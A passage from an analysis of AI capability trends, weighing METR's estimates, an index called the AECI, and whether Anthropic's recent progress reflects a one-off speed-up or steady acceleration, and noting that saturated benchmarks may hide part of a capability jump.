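The last figure equals ten years of progress at the old pace. No comparable jump has happened in the public models or in the internal ones that METR saw. Mythos, the largest single step that Anthropic reported, was 5.8 points above the trend. OpenAI's loss fell quickly, but the decline took most of a year and a series of models.

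An unchanged pace at Anthropic also looks unlikely, though METR's alternative calculations go as low as 1.1. We can't yet distinguish a one-off speed-up from steady acceleration, because both begin with a single bend and the AECI shows only one. In the table's example, the two would differ by less than 1 point after three months and by about 3 points after six. A single unusual model can be further than that from the trend line, so telling them apart would take most of a year.

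A year of measurements also can't exclude a jump that hasn't started, for the reasons Ord gives. A jump of 150 points in three months would mean 50 points a month, compared with between 2 and 3 now. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and a model that gets nearly every question right can't score much higher, so an index might record only part of the jump.
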